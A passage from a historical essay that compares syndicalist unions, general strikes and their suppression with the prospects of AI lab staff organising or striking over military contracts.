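A right to refuse projects on moral grounds would be evidence of staff leverage only once Google had to drop or delay a project because too few qualified people would work on it. A restored pledge against weapons would be about as weak as the last one unless it could be enforced, for example by an outside body with access to the contracts.

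The best evidence for Lovely's view would be Google ending or narrowing its agreement with the Pentagon while other developers kept theirs, particularly if the government threatened to punish Google as it had punished Anthropic. If the Pentagon softened its terms for every company at once, the union would deserve less credit. A research strike would be informative even if Google conceded nothing, because a delay to Gemini would let both sides measure damage they now have to guess at. If most of the London office joined a strike and the next model still came out on time, executives at every lab would have good reason to stop worrying about staff petitions.

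## What syndicalist unions won and how they were suppressed

No union has yet organized staff at several AI labs, so the closest evidence of what one could win comes from the syndicalist unions of a century ago. The IWW in the United States, the Confédération Générale du Travail (CGT) in France and the Confederación Nacional del Trabajo (CNT) in Spain all grew strong enough to frighten governments. They won higher pay and shorter hours, sometimes for millions of people who never joined. Repression crippled the IWW and destroyed the CNT as a legal union, while the CGT reached its greatest size after giving up most of its syndicalism.

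### The IWW before the war

In *We Shall Be All*, Dubofsky (2000) describes the IWW's main recruits as black workers, immigrants, and the migrant labourers who followed harvests and logging jobs around the American West. He judges the migrants the most militant and loyal. Migrants who changed employers every few weeks had no career with any of them to protect.

The union was always small. Darlington, in *Syndicalism and Strikes*, estimates that it never had more than 40,000 paid-up members before 1916 and peaked at between 125,000 and 150,000 in the summer of 1917. Even 150,000 was fewer than one in 250 American workers at the time. But its members were widely spread. The University of Washington's *IWW History Project* has traced 928 local unions, branches and district councils in more than 350 cities and towns, newspapers in 19 languages, and nearly 400 strikes that the union led or supported.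 Darlington counts only 150 strikes involving its activists. The project relied heavily on the union's own newspapers, whose editors had good reason to claim a part in strikes, so its strike count may be too high.

The IWW's most famous victory came in Lawrence, Massachusetts. In January 1912 the textile mills there cut weekly pay after a state law shortened the working week for women and children from 56 hours to 54. About 23,000 people struck. The IWW sent experienced organisers, who helped strikers from many countries work together and set up a committee of 56 people. When strikers began sending their children to stay with sympathisers in other cities, police clubbed women and children at the railway station, and Congress opened hearings. The woollen companies relied on a tariff that Congress could lower, and after nine weeks they agreed to raises that started at 5 per cent and were largest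 for the worst paid.

A year later 25,000 silk workers walked out of 300 mills in Paterson, New Jersey, and the small local IWW branch called in outside organisers. The weavers objected to running four looms instead of two. This strike failed after about five months. Several owners also had mills in Pennsylvania, which kept filling orders. The IWW had almost no strike fund, and its fundraising pageant at Madison Square Garden lost money. In July the skilled ribbon weavers began to settle mill by mill, and most of the others went back with nothing. If researchers struck at only one AI company, rival labs would keep working and undermine the strike, as the Pennsylvania mills did in Paterson.

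Winning a strike didn't produce a lasting union either. Darlington reports that the IWW had 16,000 members in Lawrence when the strike ended and about 700 a few months later. The union refused to sign contracts because they might have kept its members at work during other workers' strikes, so the mills had no obligation to deal with it after the strike ended. According to the IWW's own chronology, its national textile union dissolved in 1916, four years after the victory. A timber workers' union affiliated with the IWW collapsed the same year, after employers had blacklisted 5,000 of its members.

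The union also fought for the right to speak in the street. In Spokane, Washington, it was campaigning against employment agencies that charged labourers for jobs that often didn't exist, and the city banned street speeches. In November 1909 IWW members began arriving by freight train to speak, one after another, until the police had jailed several hundred of them. Feeding and guarding the prisoners became expensive, and the city gave way in March 1910. The union lost a similar campaign in San Diego in 1912, where the police used violence and vigilantes beat the speakers and drove them out of town. The tactic depended on having many people who could spend a month in jail, and on the city not doing anything worse to them.

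### Repression in wartime

Until 1917 the IWW's main opponents were employers, local police and vigilantes. The federal government moved against it once the country was at war and the union had strong branches in copper mining and lumber, which the army needed. Parfitt's *The Justice Department Campaign Against the IWW, 1917-1920* explains that officials granted concessions to the more moderate American Federation of Labor in return for industrial peace, but repressed the IWW. Joseph McCartin, who edited Dubofsky's book, finds it ironic that the IWW avoided grand gestures against the war and concentrated on practical organising, only to become a target because it organised successfully.

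Employers acted first. On 12 July 1917, during a strike at the copper mines in Bisbee, Arizona, the sheriff and a posse of more than 2,200 men rounded up over 1,000 suspected IWW members, put them on cattle cars and left them in the desert about 200 miles away. In August, masked men hanged Frank Little, an IWW organiser who had come to support striking miners in Butte, Montana.

On 5 September federal agents raided every IWW office in the country within 24 hours. They took five tons of material from the Chicago headquarters alone, including furniture and paper clips. The federal prosecutor in Philadelphia said the purpose was "very largely to put the I.W.W. out of business". The Post Office then stopped carrying the union's main newspapers and most of its correspondence. It also blocked a resolution against sabotage because it contained the word "sabotage".

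The mass trial in Chicago lasted from April to August 1918. According to Parfitt, prosecutors did not try to prove the specific charges and instead read inflammatory passages from IWW publications to the court. The jury took less than an hour to convict all 101 remaining defendants of more than 10,000 offences between them. The judge sentenced 15 of them to twenty years in prison and 33 to ten. One of those convicted was a 19-year-old who had never belonged to the union. Further trials in Sacramento, California, and Wichita, Kansas, also ended in the conviction of every defendant.

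States also created a new offence, criminal syndicalism. Idaho passed the first such law in 1917, and about twenty states had one within a few years. These laws punished people for advocating crime, sabotage or violence to bring about industrial or political change, and many also punished membership in any group that advocated it. In Washington State, belonging to the IWW was a felony from 1919 to 1936, according to Archives West's *Industrial Workers of the World, Seattle Joint Branches records, 1890-1965*. Prosecutors therefore didn't have to show that a defendant had damaged anything or threatened anyone. The US Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1927. It didn't rule until 1969 that states may punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking only if they mean to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

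A University of Washington list has more than 500 reports of arrests and other persecution of IWW members. Most of the reports come from the union's press and nobody has independently verified them, but court records confirm the largest cases.

### How the IWW fell apart

While the government was jailing the IWW's leaders, Washington and the army were also pressing lumber companies to grant loggers much of what the union had demanded. The companies introduced the eight-hour day, raised wages and improved the camps. They also accepted a company union, the Loyal Legion of Loggers and Lumbermen, which gave workers a voice but little power. Most companies kept the Legion after the war because they had learned that concessions prevented unrest better than force did. Dubofsky concludes that reform weakened the IWW's appeal more than repression did. The loggers' strikes had evidently worked, but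 the IWW, which had led them, got no credit or dues from the result.

Single men who rode freight trains to find work had carried an IWW card partly for protection from railway guards and thieves. In the 1920s, more migrant workers travelled with their families in second-hand cars and no longer needed that protection. Combine harvesters also reduced the number of workers that wheat farmers needed.

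The IWW's own decisions weakened it further. With nearly all its experienced leaders in prison, its 1919 convention barred most national officials from serving two terms in a row and threatened to deny office to any member in prison or under indictment. Its most durable branch, on the Philadelphia docks, had controlled hiring since 1913. The branch negotiated regularly with employers and charged new members $25 to join, although the IWW's constitution set a limit of $2. The national leaders thought this betrayed the union's revolutionary spirit and threatened to suspend the branch. In 1924 Ben Fletcher, who had gone to prison for the IWW, led the dockers into the American Federation of Labor.

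President Warren Harding caused another quarrel in June 1923 when he offered to free most of the remaining prisoners if they promised to obey the law. Eleven refused because accepting would imply that they had been justly convicted, and many members outside prison treated those who accepted as traitors. Members also argued over whether to join the Communists and how much power the national office should have. At the 1924 convention, delegates suspended the entire national leadership and the lumber workers' union, the largest affiliate. The factions fought over the headquarters in the streets and the courts, and only eleven delegates came to the next convention.

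Historians disagree about when the IWW was largest, and this affects how much blame the government deserves for its decline. Darlington's figures put the peak in the summer of 1917, just before the raids, while Parfitt puts it in the early 1920s. If Parfitt is right, the union recovered its numbers after the trials, and the split did more of the final damage. But the raids had removed the people most likely to have prevented a split, so the government deserves much of the blame whichever date is right.

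The IWW still exists. Seattle IWW's *The reinvigoration of labor organizing in the IWW* (2019) put worldwide membership at 6,600 and called the union stronger than at any time in eighty years.

### The CGT and the French state

The CGT adopted the Charter of Amiens, its best-known statement of principle, in October 1906. The charter committed the union to the syndicalist programme and kept it independent of political parties.

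Its members included building workers, metalworkers, dockers and craftsmen in small workshops. *Second thoughts on revolutionary syndicalism* (Van der Linden, 2011) cites research linking the union's growth to faster turnover among industrial workers. By Darlington's figures, it grew from about 122,000 members in 1902 to 350,000 in 1913, still less than 2 per cent of French people in work.

The CGT called on workers to insist on an eight-hour day from 1 May 1906. It prepared with pamphlets, meetings and smaller strikes, and 150,000 people in Paris and the provinces stopped work for 24 hours. Georges Clemenceau, the interior minister, filled Paris with troops and ordered the arrest of the CGT's secretary, Victor Griffuelhes. Very few strikers won an eight-hour day, but some won a smaller reduction in hours. In July parliament made a weekly day of rest compulsory.

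The economic historian Gerald Friedman, whose work van der Linden summarises, found that between 1895 and 1906 French governments regularly intervened on the strikers' side, and were more likely to do so when a strike was large. The CGT therefore had good reason to call big strikes and little need to save for long ones. It kept its dues low, which brought in more members but left its leaders too little money to reward branches that planned strikes carefully or punish those that struck on impulse. As the strikes grew, they alarmed officials and drove employers to organise against them. The CGT had depended on the state's help despite despising the state, and was in trouble when that help stopped.

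In October 1910, railwaymen in northern France walked out over pay, and the strike spread to other lines. The prime minister, Aristide Briand, who had once toured the country advocating the general strike, ordered the arrest of the strike committee. He also called the railwaymen up for military service and ordered them to run the trains, so strikers now risked a court martial as well as their jobs. The strike collapsed within about a week, and the companies dismissed more than 3,000 people.

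The CGT's dues-paying membership fell to 49,000 during the First World War, but the union had 2.4 million members in 1920. Darlington writes in *Editorial* that by 1918 it had already turned to legislation and collective bargaining. In April 1919 parliament passed an eight-hour law, partly because it feared unrest on May Day. Another rail strike failed in 1920, and in 1921 the confederation split between supporters and opponents of the Communists. The CGT is now an ordinary union confederation, which its founders would probably not have considered a success.

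### La Canadiense

The CNT won the clearest victory of any syndicalist union in a dispute with the Ebro Irrigation and Power Company, which supplied Barcelona with electricity and was known as La Canadiense because its headquarters were in Toronto. According to The Nation's *How the Workers of Spain Battled the Spanish Flu*, the company cut wages in early 1919 and dismissed eight white-collar workers for protesting. About 140 manual workers walked out in solidarity, and the company refused to let them back in. The workers then asked the CNT for help.

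The power workers soon cut off the electricity. Trams stopped and most of the city's factories had to close, whether or not their own workers had a grievance. According to Swarthmore College's account, 100,000 people went on strike. They wanted an eight-hour day, legal status for unions and the release of prisoners. The regional army commander, General Joaquín Milans del Bosch, declared martial law and arrested 3,000 people. He also ordered the strikers to return to work or be conscripted, as Briand had done nine years earlier, but never enforced the order. Conscription had worked on the French railways because enough men obeyed it, but in Barcelona too many people refused at once, and soldiers could restore only part of the electricity supply.

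Print workers in the CNT also refused to print notices and articles hostile to the strike, a practice known as "red censorship". This is the closest any of these strikes came to what some AI staff now want, since the printers were deciding what their employers could publish. Outsiders may dislike such power because it can be used, as it was here, to silence the other side of an argument.

In mid-March the company agreed to take the strikers back, raise pay and introduce the eight-hour day. The CNT leader Salvador Seguí persuaded a huge crowd in a bullring to accept. But the army continued to hold some of the prisoners, and on 24 March the CNT called another general strike. This time soldiers put machine guns in the streets from the start, and armed civilians helped to reopen shops and arrest strikers. The strike faded in April. The government had meanwhile decreed an eight-hour day for all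 Spanish industry, to begin in October.

This concession affected every employer in Spain, not just one company. The strikers could win it because each day without electricity cost the whole city money and almost nobody else could run the system. The demand also had supporters far outside the union. Seguí's willingness to settle probably mattered too, since a second strike over the remaining demand gained very little.

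### The employers' answer in Spain

By Darlington's figures, the CNT grew from 50,000 members in 1916 to more than 790,000 by 1920, roughly a tenth of Spain's working population. The historian Angel Smith more cautiously puts membership at over half a million in 1919, with about 60 per cent in Catalonia, the region around Barcelona. The rest included many farm labourers in the south.

Employers organised almost as quickly, and those in Barcelona founded a federation in the middle of the La Canadiense strike. Romero Salvadó (2017), in *Between the Catalan Quagmire and the Red Spectre*, notes that violence during the strike was limited to two shootings and a bomb, yet he treats those months as a dress rehearsal for the military coup of 1923. Late in 1919, employers across Catalonia locked out their workers. In the textile town of Sabadell, the lockout lasted from 6 December 1919 to 11 February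 1920, according to Bengoechea and Santos in *La vaga de La Canadenca i el locaut patronal*. A local cooperative fed the neediest families until it had to close. When the factories reopened, the owners dismissed the most prominent workers.

For the next three years gunmen fought in the streets of Barcelona. Employers paid some of them. Others belonged to the Sindicatos Libres, a rival union that recruited workers tired of constant strikes and claimed 175,000 members by 1922. Police shot prisoners and reported that they had been trying to escape. Anarchists killed employers and, in 1921, the prime minister. In March 1923 gunmen killed Seguí, the CNT's ablest negotiator. General Miguel Primo de Rivera took power that September, and his dictatorship drove the CNT underground.

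The CNT survived the ban and came back into the open when Spain became a republic in 1931. Darlington puts its membership at 1.7 million, nearly a fifth of the people in work, by the outbreak of the civil war in July 1936. After its members helped defeat the army's rising in Barcelona, they took over factories, trams and utilities there and ran them through elected committees. For a few months, syndicalists had the control over industry that others had only written about. Workers at the Hispano-Suiza car plant, for instance, switched to making armoured vehicles. But the factories had to produce mostly what the war required, and the Catalan government gradually took over decisions about materials and credit.

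A dispute over another critical system, Barcelona's telephone exchange, helped to end this period. CNT members ran the exchange and could listen to ministers' calls or cut them off. On 3 May 1937 police tried to seize the building, and groups nominally on the same side of the war then fought in the streets for several days. The CNT lost much of its influence afterwards. Francisco Franco's army took Barcelona in January 1939, and his government executed, imprisoned or exiled the union's leaders and many of its members.

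### Sweden's SAC

Swedish syndicalists founded the SAC (Central Organisation of the Workers of Sweden) in 1910, the year after a failed general strike had disappointed many members of the main union confederation. The SAC recruited loggers, miners, stonecutters and building labourers, who often moved from job to job. At its peak in the 1920s it had about 37,000 members, between 1 and 2 per cent of the Swedish workforce. It led many local disputes over piece rates but, unlike the CNT, never changed national policy.

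The SAC never faced mass trials or a dictatorship. It stayed small mainly because the larger confederation signed national agreements that raised pay for most workers, including potential SAC members. In the 1950s the SAC set up an unemployment fund with state support, which kept it useful to members but led to a break with stricter syndicalists abroad. It still has a few thousand members. Van der Linden mentions a group of Swedish miners who stayed syndicalist longer than economic conditions would suggest, because syndicalism had become part of how they saw themselves as men.

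### Repression and the unions' own weaknesses

Historians explain syndicalism's decline differently. Zimmer, in *Haymarket and the Rise of Syndicalism*, names eleven countries where state repression crushed or crippled syndicalist unions between 1917 and 1940. Darlington agrees that repression did great damage, but he thinks the Russian Revolution was the decisive challenge. It gave militants a rival model for taking power that had already worked, and many leading syndicalists became Communists.

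Van der Linden and the historian Wayne Thorpe emphasise slower changes. They argue that five conditions helped syndicalist unions grow: a radical mood, the way work was organised, disappointment with existing unions and parties, the feasibility of general strikes, and geography. Mass production and the welfare state later gave workers higher pay and more security. Syndicalist unions could then keep their principles and become marginal, adapt and stop being syndicalist, or disband and join another union. The IWW kept its principles, the CGT adapted, and the Philadelphia dockers joined the American Federation of Labor. Van der Linden admits that this is only a partial explanation, because many of the unions had collapsed before mass production or the welfare state reached their countries.

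The historian Peter Stearns took the harsher view that workers never wanted what syndicalists offered, and called French syndicalism "a cause without rebels". Darlington replies that wage demands often concealed anger about hours, recognition and control over work, and that these unions had influence far beyond their membership. Dubofsky, who is closer to Stearns, argues that most IWW members wanted a better life soon and that each improvement made them less interested in revolution. The problem is milder for lab staff who want a limit on military work, because they don't need their colleagues to want a revolution, but a large raise could still make people lose interest in the limit.

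Comparing the four unions helps separate these causes. The SAC stayed small even though it faced little repression, so a union can remain marginal just because it refuses to work as other unions do and has a successful competitor. The CNT survived years of illegality and came back much larger, despite competition from a big socialist union throughout. Repression alone therefore need not destroy a union, unless it is as thorough and long-lasting as Franco's.

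The IWW suffered from both at once, and scholars still argue over which mattered more. Some think that without the war the IWW would have organised the car and steel plants that the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of industrial unions, organised in the 1930s. Dubofsky doubts it, because even with millions of members, a great deal of money and federal support, the CIO secured its position only during the Second World War. His argument is strong for steel and cars but weaker for lumber and copper, where the IWW already had a real base when the raids came.

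Refusing contracts hurt unions less where workers could stop the job at any moment. The Philadelphia dockers won recognition in 1916 without a contract and kept control of hiring for years, because a ship that can't unload costs its owner money every day. The Lawrence mill workers had no comparable leverage once their strike ended. In an AI lab, on-call engineers are more like the dockers and researchers are more like the mill workers.

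The gains written into law lasted longest. Spain's eight-hour decree remained law after the dictatorship suppressed the CNT, although many employers evaded it. This counts against the syndicalists' distrust of parliaments and supports the view that staff action works best as a way to get a law passed.

| Union | Peak membership and rough share of people in work | Who joined | What it won | How the state and employers responded | Why it declined |
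|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWW | Up to 150,000 in 1917, under 0.5% | Immigrants, migrant labourers, miners, loggers, dockers | Raises at Lawrence; street speech in Spokane; pressure for an eight-hour day in lumber | Deportations, raids, mass trials, criminal syndicalism laws; concessions without the union | Loss of leaders, high turnover, no contracts, the 1924 split |
| CGT | 350,000 in 1913, under 2%; 2.4 million in 1920, about 11% | Building workers, metalworkers, dockers, craftsmen, railwaymen | Shorter hours for some in 1906; helped to win the eight-hour law of 1919 | Support for some strikes before 1906; later arrests, military call-up, dismissals | Became a bargaining union; split in 1921 |
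| CNT | More than 790,000 by 1920, about 10%; 1.7 million in 1936, nearly 20% | Catalan industrial workers, southern farm labourers | Eight-hour decree of 1919; control of much Catalan industry in 1936 | Martial law, lockouts, killings, a ban; destruction in 1939 | Mostly repression, made worse by violence and divisions on its own side |
| SAC | About 37,000 in the 1920s, 1–2% | Loggers, miners, stonecutters, building labourers | Local improvements in pay and conditions | Ordinary employer resistance, little repression | A larger union offered most workers more |

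### What lab staff share with them

The engineers who keep a model running are in a similar position to the power workers in Barcelona. If they caused a long outage, the government would probably step in. The French and Spanish governments both used conscription when strikers controlled a system that everyone needed. A modern government is unlikely to draft AI engineers, but it could pressure the company to bring in contractors or military staff, especially if the government used the model for defence.

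Lab staff would also be accused of helping a foreign enemy. American newspapers and officials accused copper miners of this in 1917, though most of the miners wanted better pay and conditions. The accusation would be harder to dismiss against lab staff, because the purpose of a research strike would be to delay an American lab, and the delay could help Chinese competitors. The supply-chain label that the government put on Anthropic suggests that officials are willing to treat a refusal as a threat to national security.

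The law protects speech far better than it did in 1918, so a mass trial based on pamphlets is very unlikely. Pressure through immigration rules is easier to imagine. J. Edgar Hoover, then a young Justice Department official, wanted foreign-born IWW members to be deported automatically, and many researchers at American labs are also foreigners.

Researchers also resemble the mobile workers who were drawn to syndicalism. Van der Linden and Thorpe found that syndicalism appealed especially to people who changed jobs often, such as dockers and farm labourers. Sailors carried the IWW's ideas as far as Australia and Chile. Researchers who move between labs could spread a union in the same way, but they could also leave it as quickly as the mill workers left the IWW after the Lawrence strike.

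The clearest difference between the syndicalist strikes and a strike by lab engineers is the number of people involved. The posse at Bisbee deported about as many people as DeepMind employs in London. When General Milans ordered strikers back to work, 100,000 people in the city had stopped working. A lab facing a few hundred strikers could dismiss them all, which would greatly harm its research but carry little risk of disorder.

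Most lab staff have savings that would spare them the hunger that sent the Paterson strikers back to work, but their unvested shares give them far more to lose than the IWW's members had. Public sympathy would also be harder to win. The Lawrence strikers gained support through pictures of their hungry children, whom sympathizers took into their homes, but the children of striking AI researchers would not need that help.

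Lab staff also lack an opponent they can agree on. Every worker in Lawrence could see that the mill had cut the week's pay, but lab staff disagree about whether their company is a danger or a safeguard, and many of them own part of it. Organisers would have to find a demand that most staff already believed in before asking them to strike.

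## When general strikes have worked

In March 1920, a general strike by workers and officials in Germany brought down a military government in less than five days. It is the clearest success of a general strike with an aim other than pay.

### The strike against the Kapp putsch

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, so the government ordered the Freikorps, volunteer units of former soldiers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz rejected the order. Early on 13 March he sent one of these units, a brigade of about 5,000 men, into Berlin. Army commanders there refused to fire on it, so President Friedrich Ebert and most of the cabinet fled. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

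As they left, the ministers left behind a call for a general strike, and the main union federations backed it that afternoon. The strike spread across the country on Monday 15 March, and Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, then puts the number of strikers at 12 million. Trains stopped, nobody delivered the post, and newspapers did not appear. Many strikers disliked Ebert's government but disliked the putsch more.

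Officials resisted in ways that needed very few people. Arnold Brecht, who worked in the Chancellery, had noticed after the 1918 revolution how unconvincing decrees looked without an official stamp. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), he recalled putting all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat and walking out. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Kapp's press office could not find typists or typewriters for his manifesto. The central bank would not release money without an authorised signature, and the officials who could sign refused. Kapp's government ordered its representatives to take the money by force, but they declined to become "official bank robbers".

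The mass strike and these refusals reinforced each other. A stoppage by millions also hurts the strikers, who lose wages and run short of food, and Kapp's soldiers might have outlasted it. But the soldiers expected to be paid, and a few bank officials could prevent that within days. Those officials would have been easy to arrest if they had acted alone. Kapp's government threatened strike leaders and pickets with death, and soldiers shot at strikers in several places, but the government could not punish 12 million people.

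Brecht thought poor preparation, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of senior officials contributed equally to the putsch's collapse. He was one of those officials, so he may have given them too much credit. Soldiers and police also changed sides. A battalion in Berlin mutinied on the night of 16 March. The next morning the city's security police demanded that Kapp resign, and he gave up that afternoon.

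The unions did much worse when they asked for more than Kapp's removal. Nearly everyone on strike had agreed that he should go, but far fewer agreed on what should follow. On 18 March the unions extended the strike for a nine-point programme that included public ownership of key industries, a purge of the administration and a decisive say in forming governments. The Christian unions called this political blackmail and would not take part. The others went back to work on 23 March in return for promises that, according to Schneider, the government largely broke. Workers in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, fought on, and troops killed more than 1,000 of them.

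Brecht also pointed out that officials had a harder choice when Hitler became chancellor, because the constitutional president had appointed him. In 1920 the lawful government was telling them to refuse. Lab staff would be in a similar position to the officials of 1920 if an executive or a politician tried to use their model to seize power illegally. They would have no such backing for refusing a lawful Pentagon contract. A future coup leader might not need typists as Kapp did, since a model could write and distribute his manifesto, but he would then depend on the people who keep the model running.

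### The strike that nobody called in 1914

Carl Legien led Germany's largest union federation in the strike against Kapp, but he had been much less willing to act six years earlier. In late July 1914 he met Léon Jouhaux, the secretary of the French CGT, in Brussels. According to French accounts, Jouhaux asked what the German unions would do to stop a war, and Legien did not answer.

Europe's socialist parties had been discussing a general strike against war for years. Their international congress of 1907 told them to do all they could to prevent a war but left the method open. In 1910 Keir Hardie from Britain and Édouard Vaillant from France proposed a general strike, especially in industries that supplied armies. The congress postponed a decision until its next meeting, planned for August 1914. In mid-July that year, French socialists voted for a strike against war, provided workers in the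 countries concerned organised it simultaneously. Jules Guesde, one of their leaders, objected that this would favour the country with the weakest socialist movement, because its workers would be the least likely to strike and its army could then defeat the others.

The reasoning resembles the two-lab example, in which a strike at only one lab sends business to its rival without delaying the best model. If French railwaymen had held up their army for three days while German railwaymen kept working, the French strike would have made a German invasion easier. German socialists had the same fear about Russia, where the unions were weak and the police watched them closely. Each group might have struck if it had trusted the others to do so, but they had little time to build that trust. Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France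 and Britain.

Besides the fear of striking alone, another obstacle was that many socialists came to believe their own country was defending itself. German socialist deputies voted for war loans on 4 August. The French authorities had expected up to 13 per cent of reservists to ignore the call-up, but only about 1.5 per cent did. A strike might therefore have failed even if foreign workers had promised to join it.

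Staff at rival American labs face an easier version of this problem. Researchers who strike alone may lose money, but they don't risk an invasion. Many of them know people at the other labs, and they could hold a joint ballot. They could also stop for two weeks and go back if nobody joined them, whereas a country that delayed its mobilisation by two weeks in 1914 might have lost the war. However, a strike at a lab would be harder to verify. Everyone could see whether the trains were carrying troops, but a lab can keep training a model in secret while its staff appear to be on strike.

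Rivalry between the United States and China is closer to the situation in 1914, and Guesde's objection applies even more strongly now than it did then. French and German workers had large independent movements that could make promises to each other. American researchers have no independent Chinese union to make such promises with, so a strike would slow only the side whose staff are free to organise. This imbalance matters most in a long strike. A two-week strike would use up a small part of a three-month lead, although someone who thinks the first country with superhuman AI will dominate all the others may consider even two weeks too dangerous.

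### Britain's nine days

The British government had nine months to prepare for the general strike of May 1926. When mine owners announced wage cuts in the summer of 1925, other unions threatened to stop moving coal. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, gave the industry a temporary subsidy to avoid a strike. While the subsidy lasted, officials built up stocks of food and coal, divided the country into regions under emergency commissioners and made lists of volunteers. The Trades Union Congress did very little planning until the last week.

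The subsidy ended on 30 April, and the owners locked out about a million miners who would not accept lower pay. From 4 May at least 1.5 million other workers stopped work in support. Students drove buses and trains, sailors helped run power stations, and soldiers with armoured cars escorted food lorries from the London docks. The volunteers were poor substitutes for railwaymen, and most goods trains did not run. But the government only had to keep people supplied with food and light for longer than the unions were willing to strike.

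The union leaders were afraid of what they had started. J. H. Thomas, who led the railwaymen, told the House of Commons that in a challenge to the constitution, "God help us unless the Constitution won." On 12 May, while the strike was still solid and more workers were joining, the leaders went to Downing Street and called it off. They relied on a compromise drawn up by Herbert Samuel, a Liberal politician, which neither the government nor the miners had accepted. They got no guarantee that employers would take the strikers back. The miners held out until the autumn, then returned for lower pay and, in most places, longer hours.

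Parliament passed the Trade Disputes and Trade Unions Act the next year. It banned strikes that went beyond a dispute in the strikers' own trade and aimed to coerce the government. It also cut the unions' political income by requiring members to opt in to contributions, and it barred civil servants' unions from affiliating to the Trades Union Congress. British unions therefore lost some of their rights because of the defeat, and did not regain them until Parliament repealed the act in 1946.

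Baldwin had advantages that Kapp lacked. He had won a large majority in 1924, officials obeyed him, and many middle-class people were eager to help. A lab facing a strike would also have public officials and the law mostly on its side, and a year-long recognition process would give its managers plenty of time to move projects to other offices and have staff write down what only a few people know. The managers would find it harder than Baldwin did to recruit volunteers, because a student can learn to drive a bus in a few hours but cannot take over a large training run.

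### Counting general strikes since 1980

The failure of 1926 was unusually complete. Western European governments have made concessions after roughly two in five general strikes in recent decades, according to the political scientists Kerstin Hamann and Alison Johnston and the employment relations scholar John Kelly.

In *Unions against governments*, Kelly, Hamann and Johnston (2013) found 72 general strikes in 16 countries between 1980 and 2006, and 12 threatened strikes that did not happen. Greece accounted for 34 of the 84. Britain and Germany, where such strikes can be unlawful, had none. The researchers counted only nationwide stoppages that involved many industries and were aimed at a government or parliament. They left out regional strikes, strikes by public employees against the state as their employer, and uncertain cases. They relied mainly on specialist industrial relations reports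 because some countries' official statistics exclude political strikes.

Unions were most likely to call or threaten a general strike when a government legislated on matters such as pensions or wages without their agreement. The odds were then four to five times as high as when the government made no change. Sometimes the unions' immediate aim was just to force the government to negotiate.

To study the results, Hamann, Johnston and Kelly (2013), in *Striking Concessions from Governments*, examined 75 strikes between 1980 and 2009. Governments made concessions after more than 40 per cent of them. Coalitions gave way more often, as did governments led by centre or Christian Democratic parties. The three researchers gave more detailed figures in a 2017 article for Good Authority, a political science site:

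| Strikes in Western Europe | Chance of a concession |
|---|---|
| During the 1980s | 31% |
| During the 2000s | 42% |
| Over changes to labour law | 12% |
| Over state pensions | 75% |
| Over social insurance | 87% |
| In countries with fewer than five general strikes, 1980–2009 | 89% |
| In countries with more than five | 33% |

The figures for pensions and social insurance suggest that strikers do best when they defend something most voters use. Labour law, by contrast, mainly affects union members and people with secure jobs. A strike for lab employees' right to refuse military projects would be more like a labour-law strike, while one for a law requiring outside tests of dangerous models could in principle appeal to everyone. But people disagree about whether AI threatens them at all, whereas they know what they would lose from a pension cut.

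The 89 per cent figure comes from a small sample. Together with the overall rate, it implies that only about a dozen of the 75 strikes took place in countries where general strikes were rare. The researchers suggest that frequent protest makes governments less responsive, but governments in countries with few general strikes may also have been readier to compromise from the start.

Most of these strikes lasted a day or so, too short to do lasting economic damage. But a strike a quarter of the way through a government's term reduced the governing party's share of the vote at the next election by 1.5 percentage points on average, and one three-quarters of the way through reduced it by 4.6 points. Lab executives don't face elections, so a one-day stoppage would put much less pressure on them than on a government whose laws the staff wanted to change.

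Even the overall rate may overstate how well general strikes work. Unions choose when to strike, and they probably avoid many fights they expect to lose. Concessions can also be small. In an article for the website Social Europe, Johnston, Hamann and Kelly note that Portugal changed only part of its austerity package after a strike in November 2011. They counted 51 general strikes in Western Europe between 2010 and 2014, more than in any previous decade, but found that the chance of a concession had fallen drastically since the 2008 financial crisis. Several governments had accepted spending cuts as a condition of emergency loans and could not easily reverse them. A lab that would lose customers to rivals if it slowed down is under similar outside pressure.

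### Italy's strikes over Gaza

Small Italian "base" unions called two general strikes over Gaza in the autumn of 2025. These unions share the syndicalists' preference for direct action and distrust the large confederations. One that took part, the Unione Sindacale Italiana, descends directly from a syndicalist union founded in 1912. The Unione Sindacale di Base (USB) led the first strike, on 22 September. On the evening of 1 October, Israel's navy began intercepting a flotilla taking aid to Gaza. USB and the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, then joined the second strike, on 3 October. According to Truthout, another small union, SI Cobas, had called that strike before the interception.

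Nobody has a reliable figure for the turnout. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Strikes for Gaza* (2025) reports that the interior ministry counted about 400,000 demonstrators at 29 events, while the CGIL claimed more than 2 million in 100 cities. The CGIL also said that about 60 per cent of workers joined the strike, according to LaPresse (2025). Unions often announce such figures. ANSA's *Over 70% participated in general strike* (2024) reports that they claimed over 70 per cent for a strike against the budget the year before. Even by the ministry's count, turnout was very high for a protest about foreign policy.

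The strike also caused considerable disruption. Peoples Dispatch's *Workers shut down Italy again in solidarity with Palestine* (2025), which openly supports the strikers, describes blocked ports, motorways and industrial zones. Italy's strike regulator ruled the strike unlawful because the unions had not given enough notice, but people walked out anyway.

The effect on policy is much harder to find. In late September the government sent a navy ship to assist the flotilla, and on 2 October parliament backed recognising a Palestinian state under strict conditions. Both moves came after the first strike, but Britain and France had just recognised Palestine, which added to the pressure. Many strikers wanted Italy to break off relations with Israel, but it did not. A ceasefire began in Gaza on 10 October, mainly because of American mediation.

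A much smaller action had a more definite result. On 18 September the port of Ravenna turned away two lorries carrying explosives bound for Israel, after dock workers raised the alarm and local politicians intervened. The port could meet the objectors' demand itself, whereas the national strikers were asking their government to change what another country did.

General strikes continued in 2026, mostly over living standards. Campos (2026), in *General Strike Rejects Labour Reform Package Once Again*, reports that a June strike in Portugal over labour law stopped production at many businesses and reduced hospitals to minimum services. Strikes have had the least success on labour law. French unions united for nationwide strikes in November over wages and in support of protesting high school students, and the government deployed 70,000 police, according to Naharnet's *French unions unite for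 nationwide strikes, piling more pressure on govt* (2026). Spain had its first general strike in 14 years amid anger about wages and housing, according to Oren (2026).

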